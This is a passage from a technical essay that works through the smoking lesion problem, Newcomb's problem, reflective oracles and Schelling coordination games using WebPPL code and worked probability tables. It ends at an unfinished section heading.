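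### Can an evidential agent have the lesion?

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), an essay on whether any example really favours causal reasoning, raises a more basic objection, that the standard version of the problem is ill-posed. This version assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, but if everyone follows EDT and EDT recommends abstaining, nobody smokes, with or without the lesion.

In the lesion program, `habit` and the agent are separate functions, so a programmer can write that 90% of people with the lesion smoke and then use that figure to advise an agent that never will. One defence is that the figure describes other people. Everitt and colleagues openly accept a similar mismatch between model and reality. Their agents always follow a fixed policy, but the agents' own model of the world treats their actions as uncertain. But an evidential agent should use all its evidence, including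 the fact that it reasons about lesions before deciding whether to smoke. Figures from people who smoke without thinking may be weak evidence about such an agent.

The stricter approach requires `habit` to match what agents with the same code actually do. One way to do this is to compute the agent's smoking rates, put them into `habit`, and repeat until the rates stop changing. The table gives the share of people who smoke among those with the lesion and those without it.

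| What the lesion changes | Everyone causal | Everyone evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Action prior | 96% / 40% | 11% / 0.3% |
| Taste, which agents know | 89% / 21% | 89% / 21% |
| Reliability of reasoning | 50% / nearly 100% | 50% / nearly 0%, or 50% / nearly 100% |

With a biased prior, the objection is right that smoking rates of 90% and 20% can't persist among evidential agents. But some correlation remains, because softmax agents occasionally choose the worse action. If they never did, there would be no smokers to condition on. Smoking becomes rare, and the few who smoke are even more likely to have the lesion (89% instead of 53%). An evidential agent in this population therefore still has reason to abstain, while a causal agent still has reason to smoke.

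When agents know their tastes, a correlation close to the original remains. Evidential agents who like smoking choose to smoke, and most of them like it because of the lesion. The problem is then consistent, but it no longer distinguishes between the decision theories.

When some agents' reasoning is damaged, evidential agents have two stable answers. If healthy agents abstain, smoking is worth −70 and abstaining −13.3, so they continue to abstain. If healthy agents smoke, smoking is worth −3.3 and abstaining −80, so they continue to smoke. Either belief about healthy agents is self-fulfilling, and EDT alone doesn't determine which one the agent should start from.

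### Robots that don't know what they like

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* tries to fix the problem by taking away the agents' self-knowledge. In its version, a factory has built equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. All the robots value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes.

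Each robot has one module for beliefs and another for calculating what to do. The calculating module uses the robot's utilities, but the belief module has no access to them or to the calculation. The robot's program is the taste program without `condition(likes)`, except that a smoke-lover still assigns smoking a utility of +10 in every run.

Suppose the robots follow EDT but occasionally try a random action. If smoke-lovers smoked only in these trials, smoking would not be evidence of being a smoke-lover, and they would start smoking on purpose. If they all smoked, a robot that smoked would almost certainly be destroyed, and they would stop. They settle at a rate in between. A commenter on the essay derived a formula for this rate and checked it by simulation. It gives smoke-lovers smoking 1.5 times as often as the other robots, so 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, and a smoke-lover values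 both options at −50. A smoke-lover that follows causal decision theory smokes, because it values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50. Smoking doesn't affect whether the hunter comes, so the evidential robots miss the pleasure of smoking without becoming any safer.

The essay's setup therefore gives a consistent case against EDT, but Johannes Treutlein replied with a case against CDT that uses the same kind of robot. His robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking pleases a smoke-lover but later makes it very ill, so it is worth +10 if the hunter destroys the robot before then and −90 if the robot survives. The other robots value smoking at −100 and never smoke. Abstaining is worth 0 to any robot.

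An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter is coming and smoking is worth +10. A causal smoke-lover keeps the probability that the hunter is coming at one half, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. Since the hunter is in fact coming, it too gives up the pleasure of smoking and gains nothing in return.

Treutlein thinks the robots miscalculate because they estimate how likely they are to be non-lovers, but count a smoke-lover's pleasure even in that case. Another commenter defended CDT with the example of a magic sword that rewards good people and torments evil ones. The commenter argued that someone who doesn't know which they are should leave the sword alone, and that a warm feeling at the thought of holding it would be information they don't have in the problem. The essay's author wanted a rule that would handle both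 robot examples, and suggested comparing each act with its alternative while keeping what the act reveals about the robot. Treutlein showed that under this rule, the smoke-lover in the second example might still abstain, and the author conceded this.

I think Treutlein's diagnosis is right. The calculating module has information that the believing module lacks, and a sensible design would share it between them. The essay calls the robots badly designed, though it adds that people may be ignorant of their own values in a similar way.

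A commenter tried to construct an example without the odd design, in which an agent can attempt a risky mission at once or first compute its chance of success. The commenter argued that an evidential agent would usually run the computation but would sometimes attempt the mission without it. If agents always computed first, an attempt would be evidence of good odds, so attempting at once would look better than computing. The argument fails because an evidential agent also conditions on the fact that it hasn't computed anything yet. The commenter gave up the example but said it at least showed how badly designed an agent has to be before the theories disagree.

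### Kittens, and what a predictor adds

Everitt and colleagues assign their own numbers to the parasite version. Half of all agents have the parasite, which reduces utility by 10, while petting the kitten adds 1. Among agents with the parasite, 80% pet the kitten, compared with 20% of those without it.

| | Pet | Don't pet |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential value | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 |
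| Causal value | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |

The model gives everyone the same pleasure from petting, even though the parasite in the story makes its hosts fond of cats. The parasite changes only how often hosts pet cats, like the bias in the action prior. Suppose instead that agents could feel this fondness, and that 80% of hosts and 20% of others did. A fond agent would then assign an 80% probability to having the parasite before choosing. Petting the kitten would be worth −7 and leaving it alone −8, so the evidential agent would pet it.

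Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether its followers end up with more utility, and by that standard petting wins. The result depends on which groups are compared. In the lesion example, a fifth of people have the lesion, so a society where everyone smoked would average −10 and one where everyone abstained would average −20. Smokers in the general population do average less than abstainers, −34.7 against −7.3, but only because a larger share of them have the lesion.

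Newcomb's problem formally looks like the smoking lesion. Something the agent doesn't cause correlates with its act, so P(s | a) differs from P(s), and the formulas for EDT and CDT apply unchanged. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' diagrams of Newcomb's problem, a "predisposition" takes the lesion's place as a common cause, influencing both the agent's choice and the prediction.

Adding nodes for mechanisms removes the need for the predisposition, because the prediction then depends on the agent's decision rule. The lesion does not depend on that rule. If the lesion influences the rule at all, the arrow runs from the lesion to the rule, so changing the rule does not change the lesion. In code, a programmer can rewrite the whole agent and the lesion's `flip(0.2)` will still return true in about a fifth of runs, whereas a predictor that calls the agent's function could return something different.

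## Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs the agent's own inference

In WebPPL, the most natural way to write a predictor that runs the agent's own code produces an agent that usually takes both boxes. This happens because the program runs the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the act, and changing the act in one run has no effect on the other.

Four versions of the program show what a programmer has to add to get one-boxing (taking only the opaque box) instead of two-boxing. They share these payoffs, in thousands of dollars:

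```
var payoff = function(act, prediction) {
  return (prediction === 'one' ? 1000 : 0) + (act === 'two' ? 1 : 0);
};
var other = function(act) { return act === 'one' ? 'two' : 'one'; };
```

### Encoding A: a disposition behind the act and the prediction

Encoding A has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem. Each agent has a disposition that determines what it does, and the predictor reads this disposition correctly 99% of the time.

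```
var valueA = function(act) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var disposition = uniformDraw(['one', 'two']);
    var prediction = flip(0.99) ? disposition : other(disposition);
    condition(disposition === act);
    return payoff(act, prediction);
  }));
};
```

The `condition` line keeps only agents disposed to take `act`. One-boxers find the million 99% of the time, so one-boxing is worth 990 thousand on average. Two-boxers find it 1% of the time and always collect the extra thousand, so two-boxing is worth 11 thousand. If the programmer deletes the `condition` line, the prediction is "one" half the time whatever the agent does, so one-boxing is worth 500 thousand and two-boxing 501 thousand.

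The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. With conditioning, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that such a predictor could exist today, using examinations of people, their history and ordinary statistical patterns. Neal adds two requirements to keep the problem interesting. People must have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and nothing they know while thinking should change how likely the prediction is to be right, given what they do. The second requirement excludes agents who already know their own disposition, since they would learn nothing new from their act.

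Neal thinks people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. Two-boxers object that the `condition` line counts in the act's favor something the act doesn't cause. For an agent disposed to one-box, taking one box is worth 990 and taking both is worth 991. For an agent disposed to two-box, the values are 10 and 11, so taking both is better by 1 in either case.

One-boxers object to deleting the line because the value of 501 is an average over imaginary agents whose acts are independent of their dispositions, and the predictor never encounters such agents. Real agents who act on this figure take both boxes and average 11.

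### Encoding B: the predictor runs the agent

Encoding B replaces the disposition with a simulation. The predictor runs the agent's code, with a depth counter so that the simulation eventually stops:

```
var agent = function(depth) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var act = uniformDraw(['one', 'two']);
    var eu = (depth === 0) ? 0 : expectation(Infer(function() {
      var prediction = sample(agent(depth - 1));
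      return payoff(act, prediction);
    }));
    factor(alpha * eu);
    return act;
  });
};
```

At depth 0 the agent tosses a coin. At depth 1 it faces a predictor that has simulated the coin-tosser, at depth 2 a predictor that has simulated the depth-1 agent, and so on. With alpha = 1:

| Depth | Chance that the prediction is "one" | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Chance of one-boxing |
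|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no predictor | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 500 | 501 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 268.9 | 269.9 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 268.9 | 269.9 | 0.27 |

Two-boxing leads by exactly 1 at every depth of simulation, because the inner query uses the same distribution of predictions for both acts. At alpha = 1, the softmax rule turns this lead into a one-boxing probability of 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. A higher alpha makes the agent choose the higher-scoring act more reliably, but it lowers the agent's average payoff. From depth 2 on, the average is $500,500 at alpha = 0, about $270,000 at alpha = 1, and $1,045 at alpha = 10.

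Conditioning on the act, as in encoding A, doesn't help either. The agent knows its own code, so it already knows the distribution both runs come from, and it can't learn anything more about the prediction from the act.

A one-boxer can reasonably object that B isn't Newcomb's problem. With alpha = 10, the predictor is right 99.99% of the time, but only because nearly everyone two-boxes. The rare one-boxer almost always finds an empty box. Neal requires the predictor to be about equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, which excludes this case. Some writers have suggested that one reading makes the prediction independent of the act. Neal replies that this discards the problem's defining feature, the predictor's skill.

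The predictor in B does have skill when the agents run different code. If half of them run a program that nearly always one-boxes and the other half run one that nearly always two-boxes, the predictor tells them apart by running each agent's code. An agent that doesn't know which program it is running is then in the situation that encoding A describes.

The agent in B usually takes both boxes, as two-boxers recommend, but this result gives their view little support. They hold that taking both boxes is right even when the act and the prediction are strongly correlated, and B has no such correlation. They would also regard the 27% of runs that end in one-boxing as mistakes.

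### Encodings C and D: a match or a shared value

A programmer can turn the agent in B into a one-boxer by adding one line to its inner query, after the prediction:

```
condition(prediction === act);
```

This is encoding C. When the agent considers one-boxing, the inner query discards every run in which the predictor expected two-boxing, so one-boxing is worth 1,000. Two-boxing is worth 1. With alpha = 1, the agent one-boxes with near certainty.

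However, at least one run must satisfy the condition. If the base case always two-boxes, then at depth 1 no run has a prediction of "one", and the value of one-boxing is undefined. A coin toss at depth 0 avoids this, but the same problem can return at depth 2, because the depth-1 agent two-boxes with probability e⁻⁹⁹⁹, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is too small for an ordinary floating-point number. If the computer rounds this probability to zero, it can no longer evaluate two-boxing. Lowering alpha to 0.1 fixes the arithmetic without changing the agent's choice.

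Encoding D uses a single stored decision instead:

```
Infer(function() {
  var decide = mem(function() { return uniformDraw(['one', 'two']); });
  var act = decide();
  var prediction = decide();
  factor(alpha * payoff(act, prediction));
  return act;
});
```

`mem` makes the act and the prediction always the same, so one-boxing is again worth 1,000 and two-boxing 1. If the programmer deletes `mem`, the two calls make separate draws, and the agent goes back to one-boxing 27% of the time. It also becomes far too optimistic, because the program now scores each sampled prediction directly, as flat Tom did with his meals, and so puts nearly all the weight on runs in which the box is full.

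| Encoding | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Chance of one-boxing (alpha = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the condition | 990 | 11 | nearly 1 |
| A, act passed as an argument | 500 | 501 | 0.27 |
| B, separate runs (depth 2 or more) | 268.9 | 269.9 | 0.27 |
| C, separate runs that must match | 1,000 | 1 | nearly 1 |
| D, one stored decision | 1,000 | 1 | nearly 1 |

So running the agent's code isn't enough to produce one-boxing. The agent's choice also depends on whether the program shares a value between the runs, conditions on a match, or does neither. This is true even if the agent is deterministic. Two runs of an agent that always two-boxes always agree, but when the agent in B considers one-boxing, it still holds the predictor's run fixed.

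Suppose the predictor reads the agent's stored decision with probability s and otherwise runs a fresh copy of the agent. One-boxing then gains 1000 × s on average from the shared runs and loses 1 from the clear box, so it is better whenever s exceeds 0.1%.

Two-boxers argue that if the million is in the box, taking both boxes yields 1,001. They object to C because its condition removes every run in which an agent takes both boxes and finds the million, so that payoff never enters the calculation.

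Some one-boxers should dislike C too, because the line that makes the prediction and the act agree doesn't represent why they agree. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent abstained because the program drew the act uniformly and conditioned on it matching the person's desire. Anyone who would smoke in that problem but one-box in this one needs a program that distinguishes a prediction from a common cause.

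Like functional decision theory, D makes that distinction, because only something that computes the agent's decision calls `decide`. A two-boxer will object that the agent in D is choosing what the predictor found earlier, which no one can choose now, rather than what to do after the predictor has filled the box. An evidential one-boxer will object that D requires too much for one-boxing. Neal's statistical predictor never runs the agent's decision function, so a faithful version of D would model it with a separate line of code that doesn't call `decide`, and the agent would two-box however accurate the predictor was.

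### Copying a result and running a process twice

The difference between these programs is also a basic distinction in the mathematics that Di Lavore and Román use. They draw each random process as a box, with wires carrying values in and out. A wire can split, which copies its value, or end, which discards it. Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025) point out in *Partial Markov Categories* that tossing a coin twice differs from tossing it once and copying the result. In a diagram of encoding B, the agent's box appears twice, while in encoding D it appears once and its output wire splits.

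Encoding C also needs an operation that compares two wires and lets a run continue only if their values are equal. Ordinary Markov categories can't express this because their outcome probabilities always add up to one. Partial Markov categories allow some runs to fail, so the total can be less than one, and a final step divides by the remaining total.

Copying an agent's act can give different probabilities from running the agent twice and keeping only the pairs that match. If an agent one-boxes 27% of the time, copying its act gives a pair of one-box acts 27% of the time. If the agent is run twice and only matching pairs are kept, just 12% of those pairs are one-box, because 0.27² / (0.27² + 0.73²) ≈ 0.12. The two methods agree when both acts are equally likely, so the difference doesn't appear with uniform priors.

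Di Lavore and Román use uniform priors for both the act and the prediction in their Haskell program for Newcomb's problem, which returns one-boxing.

Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, work through the same design with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the clear one. The two draws give four combinations, each with probability 1/4. The line `OBSERVE(prediction = choice)` removes the two that don't match, leaving $10 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing. To model a predictor that is right 80% of the time, they keep 4/5 of the matching runs and 1/5 of the others, which makes one-boxing worth $8 and two-boxing $3.

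This version also depends on the uniform prior. If the program drew "one-box" as the prediction only 10% of the time and the rest of the code stayed the same, one-boxers would find a full box 31% of the time instead of 80%, so the 4/5 in the code would no longer be the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers. One-boxing would still have the higher expected payoff, $3.08 compared with $1.27 for two-boxing.

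Their broader claim is that proper formalisation dispels confusion. It does show exactly where the disagreement lies, but the programming language can't settle it. A two-boxer who reads the program will accept every line except the `OBSERVE`, or will accept that line as a description of what usually happens but deny that it belongs in an evaluation of the act.

Román has also had ChatGPT write such programs, as a small test of a safety proposal in which an untrusted AI writes code whose meaning people can check. In *verifying probabilistic code from ChatGPT in observe*, the function takes the act as an argument, draws a prediction uniformly and keeps only the runs in which the two match. The function is evidential even though the act is an argument, because requiring a match makes the prediction depend on the act. A comment in the code describes the predictor as 99% accurate, but requiring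 an exact match makes it perfect.

*verifying probabilistic code from ChatGPT* describes a run of the experiment with LazyPPL, a Haskell library for probabilistic programming. An approximate sampler estimated the utility at 999.1005, which Román notes is close to the maximum of 1,000. The estimate is a good check on the program's arithmetic, but a program that mistakenly conditioned on a match would also pass it.

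### When agent and predictor simulate each other

Without the depth counter in B, or something else that limits the recursion, the agent and the predictor would run each other forever. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Newcomb's Problem* describes an agent that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of the prediction. No deterministic predictor can predict this agent correctly, however much time it has to compute.

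A depth limit always ends the recursion, and in B it gives the same answer at every depth from 1 upwards. In other problems the answer can change with depth. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where it predicts he will be. If survival is worth 10, alpha = 1 and the base case stays in Damascus, the depth-1 agent flees with near certainty, the depth-2 agent stays, the depth-3 agent flees, and so on, so the answer depends on whether the programmer chose an odd or even depth limit.

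**Random stopping** replaces the counter with a coin:

```
var prediction = flip(0.1) ? uniformDraw(['one', 'two']) : sample(agent());
```

This works only if the program draws samples. Exact inference follows both branches of the `flip`, and the second requires the complete distribution of `agent()`, which is what the program is supposed to compute. Even a sampler can run forever. If each run can start k further simulations, each with probability c, the expected number of runs is 1 / (1 − kc) when kc is below 1 and infinite otherwise. With k = 1 and c = 0.9, the average is ten runs. An agent that simulates the predictor separately for each of its two acts has k = 2, so c must be below 0.5 for the expected number of runs to be finite.

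The programmer can avoid simulation by looking for a **fixed point**, a probability p such that an agent facing a predictor that outputs "one" with probability p will itself one-box with probability p. In B, the only fixed point is 27%, since the agent's choice doesn't depend on p. In Death in Damascus it is one half, which the depth-limited agent never reaches from its base case. If the programmer moves C's condition to the outer query and scores each matching run there, always one-boxing and always two-boxing are both fixed points, but even the slightest chance of one-boxing moves the agent away from always two-boxing.

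**A reflective oracle** extends the fixed point to every program at once. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle O about other programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A query O(M, p) concerns the probability that program M returns 1:

- if the probability is above p, the oracle answers 1;
- if it is below p, the oracle answers 0;
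- if it equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

The last rule deals with the contrarian, a program M that returns the opposite of O(M, 1/2). If the oracle answers 1 half the time, M also returns 1 half the time, so the rule allows the oracle to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs simultaneously. Their proof uses the kind of fixed-point theorem used to prove that Nash equilibria exist, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

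Their agent needs only one query. Scale utilities to run from 0 to 1, and let E be a program that returns 1 with probability

(U(action 1) − U(action 0) + 1) / 2

This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent calls O(E, 1/2) and takes the action the oracle returns. E computes U by running the world with each action substituted for the agent's own. The world may contain other agents, or a predictor, that consult the same oracle.

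This agent two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. If action 1 is two-boxing and the payoffs are divided by 1,001, two-boxing is better by 1/1001 whatever the predictor does, so E returns 1 with probability 0.5005 and the oracle must answer 1. The predictor makes the same query and gets the same answer, so its prediction is always correct and the opaque box is always empty. Fallenstein and colleagues treat separate calls to the oracle as independent even when they ask the same question, and they build the agent to follow causal decision theory. Their oracle removes the infinite loop but leaves the agent in encoding B.

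No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers until they are right, but never signals that they are final. The paper describes the assumption that all players share the same oracle as harder to justify. This assumption matters little in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is strictly better and every reflective oracle gives the same answer. It matters more when the agent is indifferent and the oracle sets the probability of each choice.

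### Choosing a policy, or not knowing which run this is

The agent in B takes its own chance of one-boxing as given and chooses an act. It would do better to choose the chance. If both runs one-box with probability p, independently of each other, the agent's average winnings are

1000p + (1 − p) = 1 + 999p

which is highest at p = 1. So an agent can one-box without sharing a single random draw with the predictor, provided that it chooses the distribution from which both runs come.

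In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study this gap for agents that learn from reward. In their Newcomblike decision processes, rewards and transitions can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. They mention self-driving cars as a practical case. A car loses little by driving carefully today, but if other drivers learn that all cars of its type are careful, those drivers will cut such cars off.

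In this version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability equal to the agent's chance of one-boxing, as if it had sampled the policy once. A policy that one-boxes with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so always one-boxing is best. But under any fixed policy, two-boxing earns 5 more on average than one-boxing, so a learner that estimates the value of each action from experience will drift towards two-boxing.

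Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner, if it keeps exploring and ends up nearly always taking the action it values most, can only settle on a strongly ratifiable policy, meaning one where every action the policy takes is among the best available given that policy. Always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy here, and it earns 5, while always one-boxing earns 10. A learner that stops exploring can get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would earn. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is an even mix of the two actions. A learner that takes the action it values most, except for occasional experiments, can't settle on that mix, so its policy never converges.

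One-boxers can take this as evidence that ordinary learning is a poor way to find good policies when others can predict them. Two-boxers can reply that the result concerns which policy to have. They can agree that an agent does better by becoming a one-boxer before the prediction and still hold that taking both boxes is better once the predictor has filled the box.

Neal offers causal agents a different way to one-box. In Neal's view, near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious, as functionalists believe, then someone facing the boxes can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulation. In B, this amounts to changing the inner query:

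```
var otherRun = sample(agent(depth - 1));
return flip(0.5) ? payoff(otherRun, act)    // this run is the prediction
                 : payoff(act, otherRun);   // this run is the real choice
```

The act is still an argument, the two runs are still independent, and the program does no conditioning. Yet at depth 1, one-boxing is now worth 750.25 and two-boxing is worth 250.75. If this run is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put the million in the box. A causal agent should therefore one-box if it assigns a probability above 1/1001 to being the simulation.

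The program assumes that the simulated participant cares about the real one's winnings. It also helps only against predictors that simulate the participant. A two-boxer may say that simulation changes the problem, since some of the agents choose before the predictor has filled the box. Neal acknowledges this, but argues that if the scenario counts as legitimate, CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box.

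Neal also finds that an agent may do best to randomise when the predictor runs several unreliable simulations. A simpler case shows how this can happen even when the simulations are reliable. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. An agent that two-boxes with probability ε collects the extra $1,000 with probability ε. It loses the million only if at least two simulations two-box, which happens with probability about 3ε². For small enough ε, the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. The best value of ε is about 1 in 6,000, which gains the agent about eight cents on average over always one-boxing.

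### When both boxes are transparent

In the version with two transparent boxes, the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. This is a hard test for the four encodings, because in most of them the agent one-boxes only while it is uncertain about the prediction.

If the agent sees the million, its program in encoding A gains the line `condition(prediction === 'one')`. Both versions then value one-boxing at 1,000 and two-boxing at 1,001, because the agent can no longer infer anything about its payoff from its disposition. The agent in B gets the same two values and one-boxes 27% of the time, as before.

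C breaks down. The agent has seen that the prediction is "one", and the program also requires the prediction to match the act, so no run remains in which it takes both boxes. A programmer can repair this by letting the predictor make mistakes:

```
condition(flip(prediction === act ? 0.99 : 0.01));
```

Some runs now survive for each act, and the box is full in all of them, so the agent two-boxes. The condition that made it almost certain to one-box no longer affects the values.

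MacDermott and colleagues describe an evidential agent that takes both boxes for the same reason. Di Lavore and Román's evidential agent does not; it compares the acts before looking.

D can handle the problem by storing one decision for each thing the agent might see:

```
Infer(function() {
  var decide = mem(function(seen) { return uniformDraw(['one', 'two']); });
  var policy = [decide('full'), decide('empty')];
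  var eu = expectation(Infer(function() {
    var prediction = flip(0.99) ? decide('full') : other(decide('full'));
    var seen = (prediction === 'one') ? 'full' : 'empty';
    return payoff(decide(seen), prediction);
  }));
  factor(alpha * eu);
  return policy;
});
```

The agent has four policies to choose from:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 990 |
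| one box | two boxes | 990.01 |
| two boxes | one box | 10.01 |
| two boxes | two boxes | 11 |

The best policy takes one box if the million is there and both if it isn't, so it gets the thousand from the clear box whenever the predictor has wrongly left the other box empty.

This result depends on leaving `condition(seen === 'full')` out of the inner query. With that line added, policies that one-box on seeing the million are worth $1,000,000 and policies that two-box are worth $1,001,000, so even the agent with a shared decision takes both boxes. A two-boxer will say the line belongs there, because the agent can see the million and gains nothing by giving up the other $1,000. A one-boxer who accepts D will answer that an agent with that line in its code sees the million only one time in a hundred.

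## Coordination and games between agents that model each other

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has no goals of its own. When the second agent also has goals, each may need to predict what the other will do, so their queries call each other.

### Alice and Bob try to meet

Alice and Bob want to meet for a drink but cannot contact each other. Each has to pick either a popular bar or an unpopular one, hoping the other picks the same one. Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014), in *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, use this game to show how programs can reason about one another. It is a Schelling game, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed that people are good at settling on the same option without talking.

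The WebPPL version is in the multi-agent chapter of the textbook that StampyAI reprints on Hugging Face. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```
var bar = function() { return flip(0.55) ? 'popular' : 'unpopular'; };

var alice = function(depth) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var mine = bar();
    condition(mine === sample(bob(depth - 1)));
    return mine;
  });
};
var bob = function(depth) {
  return Infer(function() {
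    var mine = bar();
    condition(depth === 0 ? true : mine === sample(alice(depth)));
    return mine;
  });
};
```

Alice and Bob would each go to the popular bar 55% of the time if they ignored each other. `bob(0)` follows his habit, `alice(1)` conditions on being where `bob(0)` is, and `bob(1)` conditions on being where `alice(1)` is. Higher levels repeat the pattern.

The effect of each level is easiest to see in odds. The habit gives odds of 0.55 / 0.45 = 11/9 for the popular bar. If the other person is there with probability q, the runs that survive the condition have weight 0.55q for the popular bar and 0.45(1 − q) for the unpopular one. The new odds are therefore 11/9 times the other person's odds. Each level multiplies the odds by 11/9 again:

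| Call | Odds of the popular bar | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `bob(0)` | 11/9 | 0.55 |
| `alice(1)` | (11/9)² | 0.60 |
| `bob(1)` | (11/9)³ | 0.65 |
| `alice(2)` | (11/9)⁴ | 0.69 |
| `alice(10)` | (11/9)²⁰ | 0.98 |

The original Church model used a habit of 0.6. Kjellerstrand's *Schelling coordination game in Picat* ports the model to another language and estimates Bob's probabilities by simulation as 0.78, 0.89 and 0.93 at depths 1 to 3. The same rule, with 3/2 in place of 11/9, gives 0.77, 0.88 and 0.94.

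All of this depends on the initial lean. With a habit of exactly 0.5, the odds are 1 at every depth, so deeper reasoning doesn't help Alice and Bob meet. This problem is well known in game theory. Alice has a reason to choose a bar only if she has a reason to expect Bob there, and the same is true for Bob. The base case avoids this circularity by letting Bob choose once without a reason.

If their habits differ, the odds for `alice(n)` are (ab)ⁿ, where a and b are the odds of Alice's and Bob's habits. Suppose Alice favours the popular bar 75% of the time and Bob only 45%. The product is 3 × 9/11 ≈ 2.45, so both end up at the popular bar as n grows, because her preference is stronger than his. If their preferences are equal and opposite, the product is 1 and Alice stays at 50% for every n.

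Stuhlmüller argues in *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs* that earlier formalisms could apply conditioning to a model but could not represent conditioning inside one. A program for Alice reasoning about Bob must do this, because Bob's conditioning is part of the world she reasons about. The memo language, covered in the COSMOS Summer School's *memo tutorial sidebar*, lets a programmer write directly that one agent `thinks` another `chooses` something.

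### Should Alice always go to the popular bar?

Tolpin and Dobkin object to this gradual climb because it comes from conditioning on a future event as if it were an observation. If Alice only wants to meet Bob, she should go to the popular bar every time, which gives her a 55% chance of meeting `bob(0)`. Going there 60% of the time, as the program recommends, lowers that chance to 51%. Deeper recursion appears to improve her reasoning, but she already had all the information she needed at the first level.

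The program keeps a run in which Bob goes to the unpopular bar if Alice's draw happens to match. In those runs, she goes to the same bar as Bob, as if she had seen where he was going.

Tolpin and Dobkin also criticize the program for representing Alice's two wishes differently. Her preference for a bar is a probability, while her wish to meet Bob is an absolute requirement. The code doesn't specify how much she would give up to see him.

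One reply is that the program describes people, who often match probabilities when they should maximise. This defence would need evidence that people in coordination games behave as the program predicts. Another reply is to replace the condition with a softmax over explicit rewards. Suppose that going to the popular bar is worth 0.2 more than going to the unpopular one, and that meeting Bob is worth m. If Bob is at the popular bar with probability q, its total advantage is

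0.2 + m(2q − 1)

With alpha = 1, Alice chooses the popular bar with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−advantage)). If m is 0, this probability is her habitual 55%. If m is very large, she nearly always goes wherever Bob is more likely to be, as Tolpin and Dobkin say she should.

Tolpin and Dobkin would rather not start from rewards at all. They ask how often Alice would go to Bob's bar if she knew where he was heading and otherwise liked both bars equally. Suppose the answer is 90%. Alice doesn't actually know where he is heading, only that he will be at the popular bar with probability q. Their method, **stochastic conditioning**, conditions on this whole distribution instead of on a single observed value. For a distribution D that gives each value y probability q(y), the weight of a run x is

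p(y ~ D | x) = exp(Σ_y q(y) log p(y | x))

This is a geometric average of the probabilities that ordinary conditioning would use. In WebPPL, it can take the place of Alice's condition:

```
var same = Math.exp(bob(depth - 1).score(mine));   // chance that Bob is at this bar
factor(same * Math.log(0.9) + (1 - same) * Math.log(0.1));
```

The popular bar now has weight 0.55 × 0.9^q × 0.1^(1−q), and the unpopular bar has weight 0.45 × 0.1^q × 0.9^(1−q). Taking logarithms gives the softmax formula again, with m = log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2. The average comes before the exponential, as it did when Tom's program had its inner query.

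The table compares the original program with stochastic conditioning, assuming Bob reasons the same way as Alice. Each call counts as a level, so `bob(0)` is level 0, `alice(1)` is level 1 and `alice(10)` is level 19.

| Level | Condition on meeting | Stochastic conditioning, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 19 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
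| limit | 1 | 0.85 |

At level 1 the two programs are almost identical, which is a problem for Tolpin and Dobkin because they called the 60% figure irrational. They can answer that their Alice wants variety as well as to meet Bob. She would go to the other bar one time in ten even if she knew where he was, and they regard this as part of what she wants. But then their criticism applies only to an Alice who wants only to meet Bob, and their method can't represent her exactly, because setting the 90% to 100% gives both bars a weight of zero unless Bob's choice is certain.

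The programmer can get close by using 99.9%. Stochastic conditioning fixes the two-languages problem because the code now specifies how strong both wishes are. It makes the same predictions as softmax with rewards, so the choice between them depends on whether probabilities or rewards are the better starting point for describing Alice.

### Where the levels lead

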